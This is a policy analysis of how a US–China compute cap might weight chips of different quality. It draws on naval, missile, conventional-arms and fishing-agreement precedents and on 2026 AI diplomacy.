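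Sharing would also weaken the reward for research. A laboratory that had to share every discovery would have a reason to keep its best ones secret, and inspectors would again have to prove that it knew more than it had disclosed.

Delaying the sharing of methods would preserve some of the reward for inventing them. Suppose the leading laboratories make their algorithms three times as efficient each year and must share every method after six months. Their algorithms would then be at most about 1.7 times as efficient as those of a state that adopted the shared methods immediately. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the gap could reach about 3.2 times. No one would have to measure an efficiency multiplier, but the gap would stay within these limits only if the leaders shared everything.

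## Have states ever agreed to weight a limit by quality?

An agreement that counted better chips as more units would have few precedents. The closest is a "yardstick" for cruisers that American and British diplomats discussed in 1929 and 1930. Cruisers were medium-sized warships that scouted for the battle fleet and guarded trade routes. The yardstick would have converted different ships into a common unit, as hardware coefficients would convert different chips. The two governments never agreed on it, but they agreed on the size of their fleets. Later treaties on missiles and tanks mostly counted objects regardless of quality. Weights appear in a 1991 nuclear treaty and in a fishing agreement that eight Pacific island states still run.

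### Fixed ratios in 1922

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers for Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.66:1.66 (Braisted 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*). Britain and the United States were each allowed 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan 315,000. The treaty counted a ton of an old ship the same as a ton of a new one.

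The negotiators didn't need a formula for quality because they started from the existing fleets, stopped most new construction and set a separate limit for each state. Japan accepted its lower limit after the United States promised to build no new bases or fortifications west of Hawaii. That promise made up for some of Japan's disadvantage without changing how anyone counted ships.

People argued about quality anyway. The United States kept 18 of these ships and Britain 20. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* calculates that one salvo from all of Britain's heavy guns would have weighed 142.6 tons, against 135.3 for the United States, although the Americans had more guns. One critic claimed the true ratio was five for Britain, three for Japan and one for the United States. According to Time magazine, the acting navy secretary admitted in reply that 13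 American battleships had outdated gun range and six had outdated deck protection.

Even the ton caused trouble, because in 1927 the British disclosed that they had measured their ships in a different kind of ton from the one in the treaty. In treaty tons, their fleet came to about 604,000, which made the ratio closer to 6:5:3.

### A formula for unlike cruisers

The Washington treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. Navies began building cruisers at the cap, much as Nvidia later designed chips to fit export limits. An American naval architect complained that the result was "an artificial type" whose designers had given up armour for speed and heavier guns.

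In 1927 the three largest naval powers met in Geneva to limit cruisers too, but failed to agree. The United States proposed no more than 300,000 tons each for itself and Britain. The British wanted 70 to 75 cruisers, which would have totalled about 600,000 tons. Britain had bases around the world and long trade routes to patrol, so it wanted many ships and could accept small ones. The United States had few bases in the western Pacific and wanted large cruisers that could travel far without refuelling.

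Herbert Hoover, who became US president in March 1929, looked for a new measure. He told reporters that tonnage was only one of five or six factors in a ship's strength (Hoover 1929, *The President's News Conference*). The day before, his ambassador Hugh Gibson had suggested to an international commission in Geneva that navies calculate an "equivalent tonnage" from a ship's size, age and gun calibre. Gibson offered to share the details privately with any government that asked. According to *Time*, neither Britain nor Japan had asked by the time the commission adjourned.

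Interest grew that summer under a new British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald. The US dispatch *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State* (Dawes, 1929) forwarded a letter in which MacDonald accepted naval parity measured by an agreed yardstick. MacDonald suggested that each country send one naval officer to work it out. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of state, feared that this would cause conflict within and between the two navy departments. His reply, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (State Department, 1929), proposed that the governments first settle which features to count. He chose displacement, guns and age, and left out speed and armour because he thought they depended on the other three. He did not expect the result to be "a mathematical nicety".

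In a second telegram later that month, which the State Department published under the same title, Stimson took a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard. Every other cruiser would count for less per ton if it was older or had smaller guns. In its simplest form, the formula would be

equivalent tonnage = displacement × age factor × gun factor

Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's leading authority on arms limitation, gave 8-inch guns a factor of 1 and 6-inch guns a factor of 0.96. Sailors could load 6-inch guns by hand and fire them faster, so in his view they delivered the same weight of shells and were just as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser kept 60% of its value at the end of its 20-year life, while the General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the navy secretary, put the figure at 50%.

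Under Jones's factors, a 5,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns at the end of its life is worth 5,000 × 0.6 × 0.96 = 2,880 equivalent tons. With the Board's age factor and the same gun factor, it is worth 2,400. Two groups of experts in the same navy therefore differed by a sixth on the ship's value.

### Why the two navies got different answers

The British valued small cruisers much less. Fanning (1994) writes in *Peace and Disarmament* that MacDonald considered one large cruiser equal to between two and a half and four and a half small ones. In a letter to Dawes, MacDonald called large cruisers "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft". For a new small cruiser of 7,000 tons, Jones's factor gives a ratio of only 1.5 to one.

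Each side's estimate favored its own fleet. If both navies were limited to the same equivalent tonnage, Britain could keep more small cruisers by counting each for little, and the United States could keep more large ones by counting them for hardly more per ton than small ones. American admirals had long argued that the 8-inch cruiser was second in importance only to the battleship, yet Jones's gun factor made it worth just 4% more per ton than a 6-inch cruiser. States with a compute quota would have the same reason to rate their own chips low.

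The disagreement was partly tactical, but a single gun factor also could not be right for both navies, because a cruiser's value depended on who owned it. A short-range ship was useful to Britain, which could refuel it at bases worldwide, and much less useful to an American fleet crossing the Pacific. Jones himself warned against underestimating what small cruisers were worth to a navy with so many bases.

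Nobody could settle the matter by experiment either, since the only true test was a battle. The General Board objected that the age and gun factors were subjective, because the result depended on the values chosen. It also feared that a yardstick could leave the United States in an inferior position. The Americans kept their values secret from the British throughout the summer, even though MacDonald complained that the two sides could do little without the yardstick, in a letter published by the State Department. Hoover and Stimson began to back away from their own proposal because they worried that a technical debate would draw public attention to a constantly changing set of issues.

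### How the London treaty replaced the formula

Politicians negotiated over numbers of ships while the experts argued over factors. By September 1929, Britain had reduced its demand to 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons, 15 of them with 8-inch guns. The dispute had narrowed to whether three American cruisers should have 8-inch or 6-inch guns, according to a telegram published by the State Department. In November, the Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929) quoted Dawes as saying that the two countries differed by only 30,000 tons out of 2.4 million.

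Settling the dispute over those three ships took another five months. MacDonald would accept 18 large American cruisers but not the 21 that the General Board wanted, because he expected Japan to demand more in response. At a White House meeting, Hoover ordered the Board to give him figures that represented parity under the yardstick. Stimson later recalled that Jones dismissed the yardstick as camouflage. By this stage, it served mainly to persuade Americans that a political bargain was fair.

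The United States gave way on the three ships at the London Naval Conference in February 1930. The treaty signed that April divided cruisers by gun calibre and gave each country a separate tonnage limit for each kind.

| Treaty limit, in tons | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
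| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The United States got more large cruisers, and Britain got more total cruiser tonnage. When the outlines of this bargain became public, The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) called such parity "a fiction", but said this did not matter if the powers kept their promise not to go to war.

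One trace of the yardstick survived in Article 18, which let the United States exchange any of its last three large cruisers, normally 10,000 tons each, for 15,166 tons of small ones. For those three ships only, the treaty thus valued a ton of large cruiser at 1.52 tons of small cruiser. If the United States had made all three exchanges, its cruiser total would have been 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's. The negotiators probably chose the ratio to reach that total, and did not estimate how well the ships would fight.

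The next table compares this rate with other valuations. The third column applies each valuation to the treaty's final limits, assuming all ships are new. The American draft's rate is implied by its offer to give up three large cruisers for 35,000 more tons of small ones. MacDonald's rate assumes small cruisers of 7,000 tons.

| Valuation | Tons of small cruiser equal to one ton of large cruiser | Who comes out ahead under the treaty's limits |
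|---|---|---|
| Jones, 1929 | 1.04 | Britain by 4% |
| American draft, January 1930 | 1.17 | Britain by 3% |
| Article 18 of the treaty | 1.52 | About equal |
| MacDonald, 1929 | 1.75–3.15 | United States by 2–9% |

The experts' valuations differed as much as threefold, but the choice of valuation changed the final balance by little more than a tenth. Both countries had large and small cruisers, so an error in the gun factor affected both totals.

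Outsiders could see a cruiser's guns, but they had to trust the owner's figure for its displacement because the treaty provided for no inspections. After using up its allowance of large cruisers, Japan built the Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns, declared the ships lighter than they were, and later replaced the guns with 8-inch ones.

The treaty lasted until the end of 1936. Every member of the General Board had testified against it in the Senate, and many Japanese officers opposed it too. Japan had won a higher ratio in small cruisers and destroyers than in battleships, but by the mid-1930s its government wanted full equality and refused to renew the limits. It objected to being given lower limits as a state, so changing how much a gun counted would not have satisfied it.

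### Unequal missile numbers in SALT I

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles. In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,710 launchers (1,054 on land and 656 on submarines). The Soviet Union had about 2,358 (1,618 on land and 740 on submarines), or 38% more. Each could replace some old land-based launchers with submarine-based ones, but neither could raise its total.

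The agreement contained no quality weights. When Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, defended it to members of Congress that June, he argued in effect that American quality made up for the Soviet lead in numbers. He pointed out that the agreement left out bombers, where the United States was ahead, and that American missiles were more accurate. Many of those missiles also carried several warheads that could strike separate targets, which gave the United States a two-to-one lead in warheads.

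Both governments could check the launcher limits by using satellites to count missile silos and submarines. They couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried, and its accuracy was even harder to judge. The agreement limited the launchers each side could count and didn't restrict changes in technology.

Senator Henry Jackson objected that the American lead in technology might not last, while the Soviet advantage in the number and size of missiles would remain. His amendment to the resolution approving the agreement asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels below the Soviet Union's. The Senate passed the amendment by 56 votes to 35.

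Events supported part of Jackson's argument. The Soviet Union first tested missiles with separately targeted warheads in 1973 and had begun to deploy them by the middle of the decade. In Vladivostok in November 1974, the two governments agreed to equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, of which 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with several separately targeted warheads. The SALT II treaty of 1979 also set equal totals. If a country had tested a type of missile with several such warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as carrying them, because nobody could check each one. The United States never ratified the treaty.

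The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) limited each side to 6,000 warheads and weighted them by how they were delivered. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Negotiators accepted this discount partly because bombers are slow and must get past air defences, which makes them less suited to a surprise attack. An American bomber with such missiles counted as 10 warheads and a Soviet one as 8, half of what the treaty allowed each to carry. These rates applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind.

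So the two governments agreed on different weights for different countries' aircraft. But the weights were round figures tied to aircraft types that inspectors could recognise, and they didn't change when crews or electronics improved. START I remained in force until it expired in 2009.

### Tanks and aircraft in Europe

Even counting soldiers proved hard. From 1973, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact spent more than 15 years discussing cuts to their troops in Central Europe, but they never agreed on how many soldiers the Pact had there. Western estimates were over 150,000 higher than the Eastern figures.

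Meanwhile, military analysts had developed ways to score equipment by quality. The US Army's best-known method rated each weapon against a reference weapon of the same class on qualities such as firepower, mobility and protection. It then multiplied the rating by a weight for the class, such as tanks or artillery, and added up the results for a whole division. If two armies each had 1,000 tanks, with average ratings of 1.3 and 0.9, the first army's tanks would count as 44% stronger.

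Scholars such as Barry Posen used these scores in the 1980s to argue that raw tank counts overstated NATO's disadvantage. The scores were useful for analysis but would have made a poor basis for a treaty. The class weights came largely from officers' judgement, and higher ratings for Western equipment would have let NATO keep fewer weapons.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in November 1990, counted weapons without weighting them by quality. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The treaty defined a tank as an armoured vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could rotate 360 degrees, so a Soviet T-55 from the 1950s counted the same as a new American M1 Abrams.

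The categories reflected only large differences, such as that between a tank and a helicopter. Inspectors could compare the equipment at a base with the owner's declaration and an agreed list of types. They did not need to know how good a tank's sights or ammunition were.

Counting old and new equipment equally rewarded states for keeping their best. NATO countries with too many modern tanks gave some to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which destroyed older ones to stay within their own limits. Under a quota that counted chips, owners would similarly retire their slowest chips first.

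The states destroyed more than 50,000 weapons under the treaty. It was written for two alliances of equal standing, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved within a year of the signing, and the former Soviet republics had to divide the Soviet share among themselves. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, for political reasons largely unrelated to how the treaty counted tanks.

### Large and small tuna vessels

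Eight Pacific island states, known as the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), sell foreign and local companies the right to fish for tuna in their waters. Under their Vessel Day Scheme, they agree on a total number of fishing days for each year and divide the days among themselves. Each state then sells its share. The scheme covers purse seiners, which catch whole schools of tuna by closing a large net around them.

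Larger vessels use up the days faster. The scheme's current text, PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025), sets three rates.

| Vessel length | Days deducted per day fished | Cost of 100 days' fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 50 metres | 0.5 | 50 days |
| 50 to 80 metres | 1 | 100 days |
| More than 80 metres | 1.5 | 150 days |

These weights apply to a vessel regardless of its flag or which state sold it the days. The text defines how to measure length, to two decimal places, which leaves little to dispute. Each vessel must automatically report its position at least once an hour. If it fishes for only part of a day in one state's waters, the administrator counts the time spent there against that state's share. FiskerForum reports that the shared computer system shows how many days each state has used and how many remain. A state that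 exceeds its share by fewer than 100 days loses the same number the next year, and one that exceeds it by 100 or more loses 120% of the excess.

Length is a rough proxy for how much a vessel can catch. An 81-metre vessel uses up 50% more days than a 79-metre one for the same time fishing, although it may catch hardly any more fish, so owners have a reason to build just below the cutoff. The formula also doesn't account for better sonar and nets. The PNA calls the resulting rise in fishing power per day "effort creep". Its administrator reports on the problem every year, and the states must act if it harms the fishery. They can restrict vessel size, storage capacity or the floating devices that attract tuna. The scheme handles better technology through these separate rules and doesn't change the basic rates.

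The vessel weights are public, but the member states keep their method for dividing the days among themselves confidential. The scheme has lasted despite this secrecy. In 2016 its members voted unanimously to keep it, according to Undercurrent News' *PNA sticks with vessel day scheme* (2016).

The PNA states may have found it easier to agree on weights than the naval powers did because they mainly sell fishing rights. A higher charge for large vessels falls mostly on the companies that buy the days, many of them foreign, whereas the two governments choosing the gun factor in 1929 were weighting their own guns.

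### What worked, and how chips differ

| Case | What the limit counted | What outsiders could check | Where quality entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Tons | Ships, but not their exact weight | Nowhere; each state had a fixed total |
| Cruiser yardstick, 1929 | Tons adjusted for age and guns | Age and gun calibre | A weight on each ship, never adopted |
| London, 1930 | Tons in separate categories | Gun calibre | Different totals for each state, and one exchange rate |
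| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Silos and submarines | Only in the political defence of unequal totals |
| START I, 1991 | Warheads | Missile and bomber types | A fixed number of warheads for each bomber type |
| Conventional forces, 1990 | Weapons in five categories | Weapon types | Nowhere; each alliance had equal totals |
| Vessel Day Scheme | Fishing days | Vessel length and position | Three rates for three sizes of vessel |

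Every agreement that took effect based its limits on features that changed slowly and that outsiders could recognise or the owner could declare, such as a gun's calibre or a vessel's length. None included a measure of how well an owner used what it had. Where negotiators adopted weights, they used a few round numbers or a single exchange rate agreed politically. These precedents favour a short list of fixed coefficients for chips over regular performance tests, and count strongly against a multiplier for each laboratory.

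In some ways, chips are easier to weight than warships. Inspectors can buy a chip and run a program on it, but no one could stage a battle to find the value of a 6-inch gun. However, the weights for chips vary far more. Disputed cruiser weights moved the Anglo-American balance by little more than a tenth, while the number of Huawei chips that equal one Nvidia chip roughly triples from inference to training. That difference would affect the balance between the United States and China if each relied mainly on its own chips, because they would hold different mixtures of the two.

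A fixed coefficient for chips could also be badly wrong well before a treaty came up for renewal. Naval experts expected a cruiser to lose 40 to 50% of its value over 20 years, but better software can change a chip's value much sooner.

The separate limits for large and small cruisers that worked in London might not carry over to compute at all. They held because converting one kind of cruiser into the other took a shipyard and many months, as it did for Japan's Mogami class. A data centre can switch a chip from serving users to training a model in minutes, so separate limits for those two uses would be much easier to evade.

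The naval powers also built their own warships, so none could keep another below its limit by refusing to sell it ships. China still depends partly on American chip designs and on foreign chipmaking equipment. Even if the two governments agreed on how many Ascend chips equal one Nvidia chip, China would have reason to ask for secure supplies in the bargain, much as Japan asked for limits on American bases in 1922.

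## Could the United States and China agree on an adjustment now?

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not begun to negotiate a limit on compute, so neither has had to say how many Chinese chips should count as one American chip. Their talks in 2026 dealt with accidents, safety testing and military use. An agreement on how to adjust for quality would have to accompany or follow a cap, and President Donald Trump says the United States will not slow down.

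### What the two governments have agreed

In 2024 an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI with Chinese officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese officials treated worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

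In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

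Even this modest channel needs institutions that don't exist yet. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

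Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the meeting included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

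The governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) listed safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency channel as topics for Bessent's meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen. None of these published agendas or summit accounts mentions a limit on compute.

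Trump has spoken against anything that would slow American companies. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). But in November he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), though not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

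Some influential Chinese experts are also reluctant to accept limits. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

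### How each side would want quality counted

China could hold more chips if the agreement gave Huawei's Ascends a lower rating. Under a quota equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia GB300s for each state, China could hold 400,000 Ascend 950DTs if each counted as a quarter of a GB300, or 900,000 if each counted as a ninth.

But a low rating would embarrass the Chinese government, which wants to show that the country can do without American chips. In The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says that China's growing confidence in its own chips is the biggest change since the first US controls of 2022. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026 and the foreign share to fall from 34% to 21%. Huawei also has to persuade customers that its chips are good, and a treaty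 that counted nine of them as one Nvidia chip would make that harder.

China would also gain little from a low rating for its own chips until it could make enough of them to use the larger allowance. Huawei's expected output of 320,000 950DTs in 2026 is below even the 400,000 in this example. For now, China would gain more by having Nvidia's chips rated high, because that would reduce the number the United States could keep. American negotiators would want Nvidia's chips rated low, but they would have to argue for this while Nvidia advertised their speed and Bessent said China was "probably many years behind".

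If quotas were adjusted for algorithms, a country's boasts about its AI models would become arguments for giving it a smaller quota. The table shows the quotas that would give both countries the same effective compute, based on Trump's estimates of the American lead and on Epoch AI's average. It assumes that effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year and that the leading American model was trained with ten times as much compute as its Chinese rival.

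| American lead | US advantage in effective compute | US algorithmic multiplier relative to China | US quota relative to China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (Epoch AI) | 4.9 times | 0.49 | 2 times as large |
| 12 months (Trump) | 15 times | 1.5 | Two-thirds as large |
| 18 months (Trump) | 58 times | 5.8 | About a sixth as large |

Chinese negotiators could quote President Trump to argue for a smaller American quota. American negotiators could respond by citing Epoch AI's figure and DeepSeek's efficiency. Neither side could prove its case with public data, because Trump didn't say what he was measuring and the result also depends on an uncertain compute ratio. Each side would have a reason to describe its own laboratories as inefficient, even if it told investors and voters otherwise.

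### Why neither side could take the other's word

Suppose American officials don't know whether a 950DT does a quarter or a ninth of a GB300's training work. Once China had enough chips for the rating to matter, its negotiators would benefit from claiming a ninth, whichever figure was true. The Americans would therefore learn nothing from the claim and might insist on a quarter. If a ninth were correct, China would lose more than half the chips it was due despite telling the truth.

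Actions are better evidence than claims, because misleading others through actions requires a sacrifice. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, which suggests that they find Ascends much worse for this work. Sparse Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 may be weak evidence to the contrary, because they may reflect government policy more than engineers' opinions of Ascends. In The Straits Times' *US set to open up exports of Nvidia H200 chips to China*, Craig Singleton, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says that Chinese companies want the chips while the state fears hidden access and dependence on American suppliers.

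China probably knows the exchange rate between the chips better than the United States does, because its laboratories use both Nvidia chips and Ascends, while American laboratories have little reason to run Ascends. Joint tests could reduce this advantage. Each government could let the other's engineers tune its chips for an agreed job, since they would want those chips to score highly. Chinese engineers have years of practice with Nvidia chips, but American engineers would need a cluster of Ascends and time to learn to use it.

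Inspection would help much less with algorithms, because inspectors would have to read a laboratory's code to find methods it had held back. Trump objected to this kind of access in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

China has its own reasons to be wary. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap". China's cybersecurity regulator has also questioned Nvidia about whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denies. Chinese officials would probably have the same suspicion about a meter that the United States designed and built into a chip, even if it only counted operations.

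### Ranking the possible bargains

A bargain is easier to reach if inspectors can observe what it limits, if states have few ways to game it, and if compliance reveals little about their technology. The table ranks five possible bargains by these criteria, from most to least practical.

| Bargain | What inspectors must observe | How a state could game it | What a state must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
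| Chip table in an annex | Number and model of chips | Design chips that do more than their rating suggests | Its stock of chips and where they are |
| Unequal fixed shares with no stated formula | Number and model of chips | Same, and exaggerate its needs before signing | Its stock of chips and where they are |
| Scheduled reopening | Changes in chips since the last review | Delay improvements until after the review | Performance of new chips |
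| Separate training and inference limits | What each chip is doing | Train on chips declared for inference | How its companies use their chips |
| Multiplier for each laboratory | Training compute, test results and methods | Hide its best methods | Compute records, and perhaps code |

A chip table could be short. If it rated chips by peak 16-bit performance, with the H100 as 1, a B300 would count as 2.3, an Ascend 910C as 0.8 and a 950DT as about 0.5. Either side could buy a chip and check the figure. The table would misjudge how the chips compare in actual training and inference, but neither side would have to reveal how well its engineers used them. To stop one government from delaying a new chip's rating, the annex could rate new chips automatically by the same calculation until both governments agreed on a change.

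Fixed shares could allow for differences in chips, algorithms and bargaining power without the governments having to agree on the size of each. But they would be hard to defend at home, as the naval and missile treaties with unequal totals were. The governments would also first have to decide who got the larger share. It would be the United States if the shares followed existing stocks of compute, but it might be China if they made up for weaker chips and a shortage of supply. Fixed shares would still require a chip table, or something like it, to provide a unit for adding up different chips, so the table ranks slightly higher.

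Scheduled reopening would supplement one of the other bargains. It would prevent old ratings from lasting indefinitely, but each review would give both sides a chance to demand concessions. Their trade truce shows how this can happen. In September, Trump and Xi extended it only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. After new American chip curbs in November, China extended its pause on restrictions on mineral exports to the United States. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports, however, that a Commerce Ministry researcher said China still had "many options". A review that could only add new chip models to the table would offer less leverage than one that reopened the national totals.

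Separate limits would fit the evidence on chips better than a single rating. But owners can switch chips between the two uses quickly, so inspectors would have to monitor use all year, and companies would have to show inspectors usage patterns that might reveal commercial plans.

A multiplier for each laboratory ranks last on all three criteria. It would also make the stakes very high, because the American quota could be anywhere from twice China's to a sixth of it, depending on whose estimate of the lead the governments accepted. Sharing an agreed set of methods would avoid that calculation but require the openness that Trump rejects.

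### Selling chips in return for a cap

If China accepted a cap, the United States could sell it better chips instead of counting China's weaker ones for less. An H200 does the same work in either country when equally skilled engineers use it. The rating of Ascend chips would matter less as Nvidia chips made up more of China's stock.

The United States already allows some chip sales to China without asking it to limit its total compute. Officials saw selling the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwell chips and selling nothing, which they thought would help Huawei. A January 2026 rule caps an exporter's shipments to China at half its American shipments of the same chip. In November, the H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence. Trump has suggested that the United States might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, when those chips are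 no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

In the earlier example, a quota of 10 million H100-equivalents would leave the United States with five times China's 2 million. If the United States then sold China 3 million H200s, each worth about one H100-equivalent, its lead would fall to 2 to 1. Under the January rule, Nvidia could make those sales only if it had shipped 6 million H200s to American customers.

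The United States could sell the chips in stages as China passed inspections:

| Stage | H200s sold in this stage | China's compute, in H100-equivalents | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the cap | 0 | 2 million | 5 to 1 |
| After one successful inspection | 0.5 million | 2.5 million | 4 to 1 |
| After two | 0.8 million | 3.3 million | 3 to 1 |
| After three | 1.7 million | 5 million | 2 to 1 |

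The schedule leaves out Huawei's own production. With those chips counted, the United States could sell fewer of its own to reach the same ratio. Phillips-Robins and Tan want to preserve a lead of 8 or 9 to 1, which would rule out such a bargain. Under this cap, even 8 to 1 would leave China with 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than it already has, so it would have no reason to accept.

China might not accept a cap in exchange for H200s either. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" in November, despite earlier reports of orders for more than 2 million. Both accounts could be true if companies want the chips but the government is blocking the purchases. McGuire predicted in December 2025 that China would almost certainly accept H200s because they were better than anything it could make. If Bessent is right about the orders, that prediction has not held so far. If China declines H200s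 without a cap, it would hardly accept a cap to get them. It might want Blackwell chips, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment more, but the United States would be less willing to sell those.

The security objection is that the United States can't take the chips back. China could accept 3 million H200s, leave the agreement and use them for military AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that H200s would allow Chinese laboratories to build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones, though at a higher cost. The United States would then have only twice China's compute, instead of the five times China's compute it could have had by selling nothing.

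Supporters of such a deal could reply that selling in stages limits the loss, and that the United States could expand again if China left. If China had 5 million H100-equivalents, the United States would need 15 million more to restore a lead of 5 to 1, which is about eight months of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. But this estimate assumes that American customers get all of Nvidia's chips and have data centres ready for them. A long-lasting cap would also have reduced orders, so Nvidia's suppliers might no longer be able to produce chips at that rate.

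The threat of ending sales might not enforce the cap for long. Nvidia has argued that exports keep China dependent on American technology. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* rejects this argument because China already depends on American chips and is still investing heavily in its own. Once Huawei could supply enough good chips, China would have less to lose by leaving the agreement.

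China would also have to trust the United States to keep selling. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new rules against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. Before the rules, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the rules broke an understanding between the two governments. GZERO Media expects Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November, to add more controls. A promise from Trump alone would therefore give China little assurance under a cap meant to last many years.

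### What other states could ask for

The November rules also require licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the United States considers likely routes for diverting chips to China. If a compute agreement counted chips against the country where they are located, Chinese customers could use up much of Malaysia's quota. If it counted them against the user's country, Malaysia could rent out data centres without using its own quota, but would have to tell inspectors who its customers were.

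States without leading chipmakers would want to get as much useful work as possible from each unit of quota. Since a 16-bit rating favours Ascend 950DTs in inference, a country that mainly wanted to run finished models might prefer Huawei's chips, if Huawei had enough to export. A low Ascend rating could therefore help Huawei's foreign sales even if it hurt the company's reputation, and Nvidia would have a reason to oppose that rating.

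A state with no laboratory able to train a leading model would have little use for a larger training quota. It might ask for guaranteed access to other countries' models, an exemption for small data centres, or a vote on chip ratings. It could also ask for the right to lease out unused quota, much as Pacific island states sell fishing days. Leasing would bring in money, but it could undo equality between the great powers. If every UN member had an equal share of the world's advanced AI chips, a country that leased the shares of twenty small states would be allowed to hold 2.1 million more chips, nearly twice China's estimated stock.

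China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. A central UN role would give smaller states a forum for these demands, but the current dialogue includes only the United States and China.

A few other countries have more leverage because chipmakers depend on them. The Netherlands has no AI laboratory on the scale of the leading American or Chinese ones, but it is home to the lithography company ASML. Its foreign minister has said that export controls are for his country to decide and has opposed an American bill to tighten them, according to an Egyptian news report, El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. If a cap reduced demand for chips, the Netherlands and Taiwan could ask to be compensated for lost sales in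 return for helping to enforce the cap.

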